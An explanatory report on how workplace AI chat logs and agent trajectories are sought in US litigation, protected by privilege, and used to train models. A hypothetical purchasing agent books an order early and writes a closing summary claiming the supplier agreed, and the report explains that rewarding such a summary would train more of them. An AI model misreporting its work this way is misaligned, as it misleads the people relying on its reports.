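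Each side accused the other of acting unreasonably. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence in a letter of 12 November. Two days later, OpenAI (2025) replied that de-identifying 20 million records was technically complicated and would take until the end of the month. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein on 24 November. On 2 December, Judge Wang refused to reconsider, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. OpenAI (2025) argued in an updated brief of 10 December that disclosure on this scale could not be proportional under Rule 26. Judge Stein upheld Judge Wang's orders on 5 January 2026.

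Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, gives the main arguments and the judges' answers:

| OpenAI's objection | The judges' answer |
|---|---|
| The order invades users' privacy | The concern is sincere, but the smaller sample, the de-identification and a court order restricting use of the data protect users enough |
| Most of the conversations have nothing to do with the news organisations | Conversations that don't copy articles may still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence |
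| Searching first would be less intrusive | No authority requires a judge to choose the least burdensome method |
| An earlier case gave strong protection to wiretap recordings | Those recordings were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users gave OpenAI their text voluntarily |

The answer about relevance is the strongest. To work out how often ChatGPT repeats articles, the experts also need the conversations in which it doesn't. If OpenAI ran the search, it would decide what counted as a match, and the other side couldn't easily check what the search had missed.

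The answer about voluntary use is less convincing, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a medical problem has chosen to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. Judge Stein found that Judge Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He didn't have to decide whether he would have made the same order himself.

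The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business accounts and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It can still include work that people did on personal accounts. If Dana had pasted Brightline's contract into her own ChatGPT account in 2024, the conversation could be among the 20 million. OpenAI might have removed her name but left enough about castings and prices for someone in the trade to recognise the supplier. Neither Brightline nor the pump company would be likely to know that the conversation was in the sample.

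On 15 December 2025, OpenAI handed over the sample after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions to hide such details, or roughly a thousand per conversation. According to MediaPost, the news organisations complained that some redactions covered the web addresses of their own articles. Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

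### Another 88 million logs and a request for sanctions

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that on 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, all from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. These logs could therefore contain more copying than later ones. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) described the logs as anonymous and recently discovered. The two sides were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference.

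The news organisations asked for sanctions on 9 July. Their motion makes these allegations:

- OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable.
- It destroyed almost all its API logs and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save.
- It continued to delete chats after the May 2025 order. As a result, it had to replace more than a million of the conversations selected for the sample, and it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error.
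- It said that it had no tool for searching its logs for particular content, although it had built such tools and already held 78 million de-identified conversations.

The last allegation relies largely on the second questioning of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, in April 2026. In May 2025, he had told the court in writing that OpenAI would need to design a new system to search its logs. OpenAI has said that the copies the news organisations wanted came from the same body of conversations as the sample of 20 million, and were not a new source of data.

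The news organisations want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample in its defence. They also want her to find that the logs contained, or would have contained, substantial copying of their work, and to tell the jury so. The allegation that OpenAI deleted logs after 13 May 2025 looks the most dangerous for the company. It could say that any earlier deletions followed its privacy policy and its users' wishes. After that date it was under a direct order, and a court can punish a party for disobeying a discovery order without proof that it meant to hide evidence.

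OpenAI replied on 14 August that the news plaintiffs' motion for discovery sanctions relied on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterisation of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Microsoft also opposed the motion, warning of "significant spillover prejudice" to its own defence (Whitford, *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*, 2026).

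The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion. It dismissed some claims by the Times and the publisher Ziff Davis in August, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting on 2 November for a ruling on fair use. By July the Times had spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Few employers or workers could afford to fight over logs on this scale.

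### The chief executive who deleted his chats

Ordinary business disputes are more likely to involve a few conversations. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a chief executive used ChatGPT to plan how to get out of a contract. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a state court with its own rules, decided the case on 16 March.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept operational control, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. In May 2025, Krafton's finance team forecast in its base case that a new game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger an extra payment of $191.8 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought his company had already overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover".

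On 2 June, Maria Park, a Krafton executive, warned Kim over Slack, a workplace messaging service, that firing the three for cause probably wouldn't cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim consulted ChatGPT, then complained to Park on Slack that the chatbot "starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out".

Kim later deleted that chat. He admitted at trial that he had deleted specific, relevant ChatGPT logs. But his Slack message to Park survived, as did a strategy that ChatGPT had prepared in case the two companies failed to reach a deal. Kim had shared that strategy with Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon.

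The strategy recommended these steps, among others:

1. Tell fans that protecting the game's quality came first.
2. Take control of the studio's publishing rights on Steam, an online games shop.
3. Prepare legal materials and "log all communications".

Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, locked the studio out of Steam and had its lawyers write to the founders. On 1 July, it dismissed all three leaders, saying they planned to release the game too early.

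Vice Chancellor Will, the judge, found that Krafton's later reasons for the dismissals were pretexts and that the company had been trying to avoid the payment. She put Gill back in charge of the studio and gave it more time to earn the payment. The surviving messages helped her establish Krafton's motive because Kim had written them to colleagues before the dismissals.

Deleting the chat therefore did little to protect Krafton, but it limited what the court could learn. For the conversation of 2 June, the judge had only Kim's one-line account of the answer and no record of his question. Kim might have asked whether Krafton could lawfully avoid paying or how to get away with not paying. Park had already warned him about a lawsuit, so there is a strong argument that Kim should have kept the chat from the day he wrote it. If he had used a workspace like Microsoft's and Krafton had put his mailbox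 on hold, deleting the chat would have removed it from his view but not from the preserved records.

### The lawyer who closed his account

A lawyer in Alabama paid a much higher price for deleting his logs. H. Gregory Harp represented a client who was suing Regions Bank.

Harp's brief in the case contained four invented quotations, which he attributed to real court decisions. He said he had used ChatGPT only for a general search and that it hadn't written any of the brief. Judge Harold Mooty ordered him to produce his ChatGPT history.

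Three days later, on 23 April 2026, Harp deleted his account. According to eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account*, he asked for a partial refund so that his access would end immediately rather than at the end of the billing period. Surviving emails about the subscription showed that he had bought a paid ChatGPT account four days before filing the brief, although he had testified that he used the free version.

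On 21 May, the judge found that Harp had acted in bad faith, and he inferred that the missing history would have shown that ChatGPT produced the false quotations. He reprimanded Harp publicly, removed him from the case, suspended him from practising in that federal district for six months and referred him to the state bar. Harp also had to send the decision to his clients, and to the opposing lawyers and judges in all his pending cases.

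The judge punished Harp for the false quotations and his lack of candour as well as for the deletion, and said that lawyers may use AI responsibly. Intent was unusually easy to prove because Harp had a direct order and a deadline. It would be much harder to prove against the pump company, whose vendor's software deleted the log on schedule before anyone had mentioned a lawsuit.

### How Canada compares

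Canadian courts would probably reach similar results, but some requests for prompts might have to meet a stricter test. According to *Are AI Prompts by Company Personnel Producible in Litigation?*, by the law firm Lawson Lundell, a party in Alberta must produce a record if it is relevant and material, in the party's possession or control, and proportionate to the case. To be material, the record must be reasonably likely to help significantly in deciding an issue, judging someone's credibility or calculating damages. The firm said no Canadian court had yet ruled on AI prompts.

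On this test, a request may fail if emails and other documents already show what someone knew or did. Prompts matter more when other evidence is missing. For example, a manager might have asked an AI tool to draft reasons for dismissing someone before any record of poor performance existed. A departing employee might have used one to rewrite trade secrets, leaving the prompt as the only evidence from the time.

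The pump company could use the test to resist Brightline's request for the trajectory, since the emails already show that Brightline never confirmed the price. Brightline would have a better argument if it accused the company of acting in bad faith, because the trajectory might show how the agent came to book the order.

The Canadian law firm Lawson Lundell finds it hard to imagine a case that would justify disclosing all of a company's AI interactions. The duty to preserve is much the same as in the US, and it covers relevant prompts even if an employee wrote them in a personal account. But the other side would probably have to get those prompts from the employee, who may have deleted them or left the company.

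## When legal privilege protects a conversation with an AI

A company or worker who has preserved a relevant chat may still be able to withhold it from the other side under US attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Since February 2026, judges have ruled on several conversations that people involved in court cases had with AI without a lawyer's direction, and they disagree about how far work-product protection extends.

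### What each protection requires

Attorney-client privilege covers a communication that meets three conditions:

1. It is between a client and their lawyer.
2. They intend to keep it confidential, and they do.
3. Its purpose is to get or give legal advice.

In federal civil cases, work-product protection under Rule 26(b)(3) covers documents and other tangible things that a party or its representative prepares "in anticipation of litigation or for trial". The other side can still get this material if it has a substantial need for it and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship. A lawyer's opinions and theories have stronger protection.

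People also lose the two protections in different ways. Showing a privileged letter to a friend usually ends the privilege, while work product generally loses its protection only if someone discloses it to an opponent or makes it much more likely that an opponent will get it. This difference matters for AI because every prompt goes to another company's computers.

Neither protection covers the facts themselves. If Dana tells a lawyer that she never saw a confirmation from Brightline, Brightline can't demand to know what she told the lawyer, but it can still ask her whether she saw a confirmation.

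### The 31 documents in Heppner's home

The Southern District of New York issued the first ruling on a represented person's chats with an AI in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Bradley Heppner, a financial executive who knew he was the target of a fraud investigation, used Claude to write reports on the arguments he might make in his defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to do this. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these conversations.

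Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege. They argued that he had typed in information he got from them, that he had made the documents in order to talk to them, and that he had later shared the contents with them. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on the claim. He rejected it on 10 February and published his reasons a week later.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the privilege claim. He also found that the conversations weren't confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited Judge Stein's decision on the 20 million ChatGPT logs, in which Stein gave little weight to users' privacy in text they had voluntarily given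 to OpenAI.

Rakoff found the third condition, the purpose of the conversations, harder to decide. Because Heppner had acted on his own, Rakoff asked whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, not whether he planned to discuss the results with his lawyers. Prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and it replied that it couldn't provide formal legal advice. That reply is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted when he typed his prompts.

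Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards didn't make Heppner's documents privileged. Rakoff added that Heppner had given up any privilege in the legal advice he typed into Claude. By that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to understand it could lose protection for the email's contents as well as for the chat.

The work-product claim failed separately, because Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for the documents, and they conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them.

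Under *United States v. Kovel* (1961), privilege can extend to people who help a lawyer give advice, such as an accountant who explains a client's finances. Rakoff wrote that Claude "might arguably" have filled a similar role if the lawyers had told Heppner to use it. He didn't decide whether it would have, or whether Anthropic's privacy terms would still have defeated the privilege claim.

A jury convicted Heppner in May. Kelly (2026) reports in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that the court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and that he plans to appeal.

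### Why Warner kept her chats

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a judge in Detroit reached the opposite result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (E.D. Mich. 2026). Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment lawsuit after her lawyers withdrew. The companies she was suing demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the case.

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused the companies' request. They had made it after the deadline for discovery, and he thought the information was irrelevant or, at best, out of proportion to the case. He also held that Rule 26(b)(3) protected the information because Warner had prepared it for her own lawsuit. He found that she hadn't given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and ChatGPT was not her opponent.

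| | Heppner | Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal prosecution | Civil employment lawsuit |
| Legal help | Had lawyers, who hadn't asked him to use Claude | Represented herself |
| How the other side sought the chats | Search warrant | Discovery request |
| What the judge thought work product protects | Lawyers' thinking | Anything a party prepares for a lawsuit |
| Effect of sending text to an AI company | Ended confidentiality, so no privilege | Didn't matter, because the AI company wasn't an opponent |

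The most important factual difference between the cases is that Warner had no lawyer. She represented herself, so her own preparation was also her advocate's. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that the judges applied the same principles to different facts.

The judges also disagreed about the law. Rakoff rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier ruling from his own district that had protected a civil plaintiff's material without proof that a lawyer directed the work. An employee who has a lawyer but uses ChatGPT on her own initiative could therefore lose under Rakoff's reasoning but win under Patti's.

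### Contract terms for confidential material

The District of Colorado's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026) followed Patti on 30 March. Archie Morgan was also representing himself against a former employer. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that he could claim work-product protection for his preparation with AI. She compared chatbots to Gmail, whose users keep some privacy even though Google can access their messages.

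But Morgan had apparently put some of V2X's confidential information into an AI tool. The judge ordered him to name any tool he had used this way, because he hadn't shown how the name would reveal his thinking. She also amended the protective order, which limits what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. Neither side may now upload such material unless its contract with the AI provider:

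- prohibits the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model;
- prohibits it from disclosing inputs to anyone else, unless this is essential to delivering the service and the recipient accepts equally protective duties; and
- lets the customer remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

A party that relies on such a contract must keep written proof of these terms. The judge accepted that the terms would rule out most free and cheap tools and so put people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

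The deletion requirement could rule out some business products too. Ordinary customers of OpenAI's API can't delete the abuse monitoring logs before they expire. A company that wanted to upload Brightline's confidential documents might therefore need zero data retention, and would have to check the exceptions to it.

### Rulings since the spring

*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two state-court rulings from June. In one, *Tate*, a Texas business court protected a company executive's ChatGPT conversations about a lawsuit, even though the company had lawyers. The Texas rule, much like the federal one, covers material prepared "by or for a party". The executive still had to hand over pages that weren't work product and identify every discovery document he had shared with ChatGPT. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* notes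 that the court did not decide whether sharing those documents had breached the protective order.

The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York trial judge quashed the plaintiffs' subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented man's entire account, including every prompt and upload he had used to draft his court filings. Had she allowed it, plaintiffs could have bypassed the user by going to the AI company, and work-product protection would have done little for anyone whose AI company kept a copy of this material.

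The Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach sued Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation, and he tried to withhold all his conversations with AI. In October, a federal magistrate judge in Florida agreed that work-product protection doesn't require a lawyer's direction, but required evidence that Boteach had prepared each document for litigation, according to the law firm Crowell's case tracker (2026). Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats* reports that the hotel can obtain some of the chats, which might show whether Boteach meant to harm it.

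Expert witnesses' prompts may get less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert's team used AI to pick the documents she would review. A federal judge held that her side had to disclose the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete set.

### The argument over confidentiality

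In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree that Heppner should have lost, but they think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude wasn't a lawyer. They object to his reasoning about confidentiality.

One objection to Rakoff's reasoning is that it could expose almost anything a client writes online, because Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's. Law firms and companies already store privileged documents with cloud providers, and the American Bar Association lets lawyers send client information through outside services if they take reasonable steps to protect it. Rakoff had anticipated a version of this argument and answered that using a cloud word processor isn't "intrinsically privileged". That doesn't answer the objection. A letter asking a lawyer for advice is privileged because of its recipient and purpose,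 and writing it in Google Docs shouldn't remove the privilege.

A better defence is that the ruling depends on particular terms. The National Law Review attributes the ruling to a consumer policy that allowed training and disclosure, and to the lack of any direction from a lawyer. On this reading, a business contract that forbids training and disclosure could lead to a different result.

Curl and Kshirsagar also argue that confidentiality should depend on what users reasonably expect, because few people read privacy policies. They cite a New Jersey case in which an employee kept her privilege after using personal email on a work computer, despite her employer's monitoring policy. They also cite a 2024 federal appeals ruling that Google's terms didn't end a user's expectation of privacy from the government. The second case supports them less because it concerned government searches. Judges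 have a reason to interpret privilege more narrowly than protection from searches, because privilege keeps relevant evidence from a court.

They also say Rakoff was inconsistent, because he treated Claude as software when he denied that it could be a lawyer, then as a third party when he found that Heppner had shared his secrets. But both descriptions can be true, because Claude is software and Anthropic is a company that receives what users type into it.

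Finally, they argue that a client who uses a cheap AI translator to talk to her lawyer could lose the protection that a richer client keeps. Privilege can cover an interpreter or accountant who helps a lawyer and client communicate, but legal interpreters charge $50 to $150 an hour and forensic accountants $300 to $500. Lawyers could reduce the problem by telling clients which tools to use, if courts accept the possibility that Rakoff left open, though that helps less when a client can barely afford the lawyer's time.

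The critics are right that merely sending text through another company's software shouldn't end confidentiality. But they also call Rakoff's work-product holding sound, although later civil judges have declined to follow it and McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls it surprising. The work-product holding matters more than the privilege holding in most workplace disputes, because workers and managers usually consult chatbots without a lawyer.

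### Three chats at the pump company

Suppose a warehouse manager asks the company's assistant how to dismiss a worker who keeps complaining about her supervisor. The company's contract may keep the conversation confidential, but attorney-client privilege doesn't apply because no lawyer is involved. If the manager is handling a staff problem and expects no lawsuit, work-product protection doesn't apply either. Forwarding the chat to the company's lawyer the next day wouldn't create either protection.

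The company would have a better claim if the worker had already threatened to sue and the manager was preparing the company's response. The Texas and Florida rulings would support that claim even if no lawyer had asked for the work, while Rakoff's reasoning would not. The company would still have to show that the manager was preparing for the lawsuit and not just looking for a way to get rid of the worker.

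If the worker uses her personal ChatGPT account to prepare a complaint, attorney-client privilege again doesn't apply. If she only wants the personnel department to move her to another shift, she probably isn't anticipating litigation, and her drafts may be open to discovery in a later lawsuit. If she is preparing a lawsuit and representing herself, *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini* all support protecting her drafts. Hiring a lawyer later shouldn't remove that protection, since the federal rule covers what a party prepares. But if she already has a lawyer and consults ChatGPT without telling them, whether her drafts are protected may depend on the judge.

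The company's in-house lawyer has the strongest position. Suppose Brightline has threatened to sue, and she asks an approved AI tool to find weaknesses in the company's case. She is preparing for litigation as the company's representative, so her prompts should be work product, and those that reveal her legal theories should get the stronger protection. In *Warner*, Patti protected two internal investigation reports under both doctrines because the companies had prepared them in anticipation of litigation. If she tells Dana to use the tool to prepare a timeline for her, the company can also try arguing that the tool acted as a lawyer's agent, a possibility Rakoff left open.

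An approved tool doesn't protect everything she types. If she uses it to negotiate a cheaper steel contract, she is giving business advice, which isn't privileged. She should also limit which administrators can read her chats, so the company can show it kept them confidential. Uploading the trajectory of Dana's agent doesn't make it privileged, though her analysis of it may be. The agent generated the trajectory while buying castings, before anyone expected a lawsuit, and Brightline can still ask for it.

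## How workplace logs are used to train models

Brightline wants the log of Dana's purchase as evidence. The agent's vendor may want it because a log of real work, including mistakes, can help train a better purchasing agent. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. If the vendor trains on Dana's log, this will affect a product that other customers use, and deleting the file won't reverse the effects.

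### From log to model

Developers differ in the details, but the work usually goes like this:

1. **Selection.** Engineers take logs from accounts whose terms allow training. They discard duplicates, damaged entries and exchanges too trivial to teach anything.
2. **Removing personal data.** Software deletes or replaces names, email addresses, passwords and similar details.
3. **Scoring.** Each log gets a mark. The mark may come from the user, who clicked a thumbs-up or kept the text, or from the task itself, for example because the finished program passed its tests.
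4. **Training.** In supervised fine-tuning, the model practises reproducing good examples word for word. In reinforcement learning, each output earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.
5. **Testing.** The developer checks that the new version hasn't become worse at other things, then releases it.

Personal data is hard to remove completely. A filter can easily find Dana's email address, but it is less likely to flag that a buyer of Brightline castings spent a particular Wednesday in hospital, which would identify her to anyone in her office.

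### Two code suggestions

Suppose that after the dispute Tomas, a programmer at the pump company, changes the order software so that no agent can alter a price without the supplier's written confirmation. His coding tool predicts the next few lines as he types. It suggests a line that blocks the price change if the confirmation is missing, and he presses Tab to accept it. Then it suggests emailing every supplier about the new rule. He ignores that and types something else.

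Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on choices like these. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the scoring. With its numbers, Tomas's two suggestions would go through these steps.

| Step | Line that blocks the change | Line that emails suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Surrounding code, the suggestion, "accepted" | Surrounding code, the suggestion, "rejected" |
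| Selection | Used if his account allows training | Used if his account allows training |
| Personal data | Nothing to remove | A filter replaces a supplier's address |
| Score | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Effect of training | More likely in similar code | Less likely in similar code |

With these scores, the model does better by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. If that chance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, while showing nothing scores zero. A suggestion with a 40% chance scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15. Cursor's real formula also accounts for the suggestion's size and what the model might suggest next.

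The training software calculates which small changes to the model's weights would have made each suggestion more likely, then multiplies those changes by the suggestion's score, so a positive score makes the suggestion more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. Tomas's two choices alone would have almost no effect, but the tool handled over 400 million requests a day when Cursor described it.

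The calculation works only on suggestions made by the version of the model in training. Cursor therefore has to keep releasing new versions and collecting users' choices about their suggestions, a cycle that took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

However, a "rejected" suggestion may not be a bad one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method in which the software records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a phone call distracted Tomas during that time, a good line of code would get a lower score.

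### Why the outcome matters

Cursor can't learn much about quality from Tomas pressing Tab either, because he might accept a line and delete it a minute later. For Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, Cursor also looks at what happens afterwards. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs tests.

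In a comparative test with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day. Its engineers prefer live use to simulations because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

For similar reasons, an agent's trajectory is more useful for training than a conversation. Suppose the vendor had only Dana's instruction and a closing summary in which the agent reported that Brightline had agreed and the order was booked. If Dana read the summary in hospital and clicked the thumbs-up, the exchange would look like a success whether or not the summary was true, and training on it would teach the model to write more summaries like it.

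The trajectory contains Brightline's automatic reply, so a reviewer or another model could spot where the agent went wrong. Engineers could also rebuild the task with a simulated supplier and let new versions of the agent attempt it thousands of times. But the trajectory would still need to be labelled with the right outcome. At 01:20 the order system showed order 8841 as booked, which an automatic scorer might count as success. Brightline's invoice at the old price didn't arrive until 25 September.

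Even then, a bad outcome doesn't show which steps were wrong. The agent read the contract correctly and looked up the right index, but then changed the price too early and misread an email. If the vendor gave the whole night a negative score, training would also discourage the steps the agent got right. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer jobs, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

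A vendor therefore has good reasons to want the trajectory together with the invoice, the complaint and whatever the pump company eventually paid. The pump company holds much of this in its systems, which gives it something to bargain with.

### Who may train on what

Most large providers don't train models on business customers' data by default, but they do train on data from personal accounts unless the user opts out. The details of these policies have changed twice in ways that affect workplaces.

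Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would start using data from personal Claude accounts for training if users allowed it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users had until 8 October to choose, after which they couldn't continue using Claude until they did. Anthropic stores the conversations of people who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who don't. The change applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms that users could still choose whether to allow training when the policy changed again on 8 July 2026.

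GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, announced a policy change on 25 March 2026 in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*. From 24 April, it would train on data from its Copilot plans for individuals unless users opted out. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant, separate from Microsoft's workplace Copilot. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

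| Account | Does the provider train on it? | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on these plans | If the user allows it | Chats flagged for safety review |
| Claude's business plans and API | Not by default | Feedback that a user submits |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Unless the user opts out | Code repositories owned by enterprises |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | |
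| Personal ChatGPT | Unless the user opts out | |
| ChatGPT's business plans and OpenAI's API | Not by default | Data that the customer chooses to share |

Users may not expect the exceptions. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if a conversation on a personal account triggers a safety review, Anthropic may use it to train models for its safeguards team even if the user refused training. The business version allows training on chats when someone sends feedback with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Dana could therefore make a conversation about Brightline's prices available for training with one click, although her employer had chosen an account that excludes training.

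When someone on an individual plan uses Copilot on code in a private repository, GitHub may train on the parts Copilot reads unless the person opts out. It may also use file names, comments and the way the user moves around the project. GitHub can share this data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. It doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage.

If the pump company's code is in an ordinary private repository and Tomas uses his own Copilot Pro plan, his personal setting determines whether GitHub can train on his employer's code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* deals with this by approving Copilot only through licences the university manages. Staff can't use a personal plan on the university's code unless they have turned training off and got written approval in advance.

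Opting out with the model provider doesn't determine whether an application vendor may train on the logs. If the pump company buys its agent from a vendor that uses OpenAI's API, OpenAI's promise applies only to OpenAI. The vendor needs its own permission to train on the trajectory. The pump company can check the vendor's contract for it, where it may be worded as a right to "improve the service".

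The pump company may not be completely free to train on its own logs either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms have restricted using outputs to develop competing models, so the company could own the text of Dana's trajectory without having the right to build a rival purchasing agent from it.

### Employers that train on their own staff

An employer that builds AI models can train them on logs of its own staff's work instead of buying logs. GitHub had been training on Microsoft employees' interactions with Copilot for about a year before it turned to customers' interactions. It reported that programmers accepted more suggestions in several programming languages as a result, and said it would add GitHub employees' data. Its announcement gave customers an opt-out but didn't mention one for employees.

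In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which would record how US employees used ordinary software by capturing mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on their work computers. An agent that operates a computer needs examples of what was on the screen and what a person did next, which chat logs don't contain. According to a Meta spokesperson quoted in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), models needed examples of people clicking buttons and using dropdown menus. The company said it had safeguards for sensitive content and wouldn't use the data for any other purpose.

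Meta employees couldn't refuse tracking at first. The company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told them there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. He had also described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them, Platformer reported in *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta was preparing to cut up to a fifth of its workforce at the time, so it isn't surprising that some employees thought they were training their replacements.

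Employees also worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. After weeks of protest, Meta let them pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). The memo announcing these changes also promised to reduce the drain on laptop batteries. Employees had complained that their home internet use had jumped because the software sent so much data.

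The pause button on Meta's employee-tracking tool protected only the person who pressed it. The tool could draw on more than 200 apps and websites and capture messages sent to US staff, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. A colleague in Dublin might therefore have her words recorded on a screen in California. Meta said it had told non-US staff this could happen (HR Grapevine, 2026), but they could prevent it only by not writing to American colleagues.

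Meta suspended the programme in June after an engineer found that people across the company could access the collected data. Employees also opposed the collection, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap it. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company hadn't said whether it had trained any model on the data. If it had, the suspension would not remove what that model had learned.

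Meta's reasoning about training data is plausible, since people rarely write down how they use a dropdown menu. But Meta could have recruited volunteers or paid people to perform invented tasks on computers with no personal files, which would have kept immigration papers out of the data. Invented tasks may leave out the interruptions and odd workarounds of a real office, though.

### Selling old messages and documents

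AI developers can also obtain records of work without giving the people who did it much say. Roytburg describes reports that OpenAI, through a data company called Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other work from previous jobs. The contractors were told to remove confidential material first. Each contractor therefore has to decide what a former employer would consider confidential, and the employer may never learn of the upload.

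Companies that are closing down have started to sell whole archives of their work records. Forbes reported in April 2026, in an article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, that the transcription company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, emails and tickets from the task tracker Jira as it shut down. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork when start-ups close, helped arrange the sale and has since launched a marketplace for such material.

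Buyers use failed companies' Slack and email archives to build simulated offices where agents can practise, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. An old ticket is useful because it often records the whole case: a customer's complaint, several failed fixes, and the message confirming that the final one worked. TechSpot, which also relies on Forbes, reports that SimpleClosure has arranged nearly 100 deals, at prices from $10,000 to $100,000, and that personal data is removed before a sale.

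The strongest argument for these sales is that creditors and investors recover some money from records that would otherwise be worthless. The people who wrote the messages usually get nothing and may not know about the sale. Removing their names gives them only limited protection, because in a company with eight employees, having run payroll and complained about the founder can be enough to identify someone. In Europe, the buyer and seller would also need a legal basis under data-protection law for handling any details that still identified someone.

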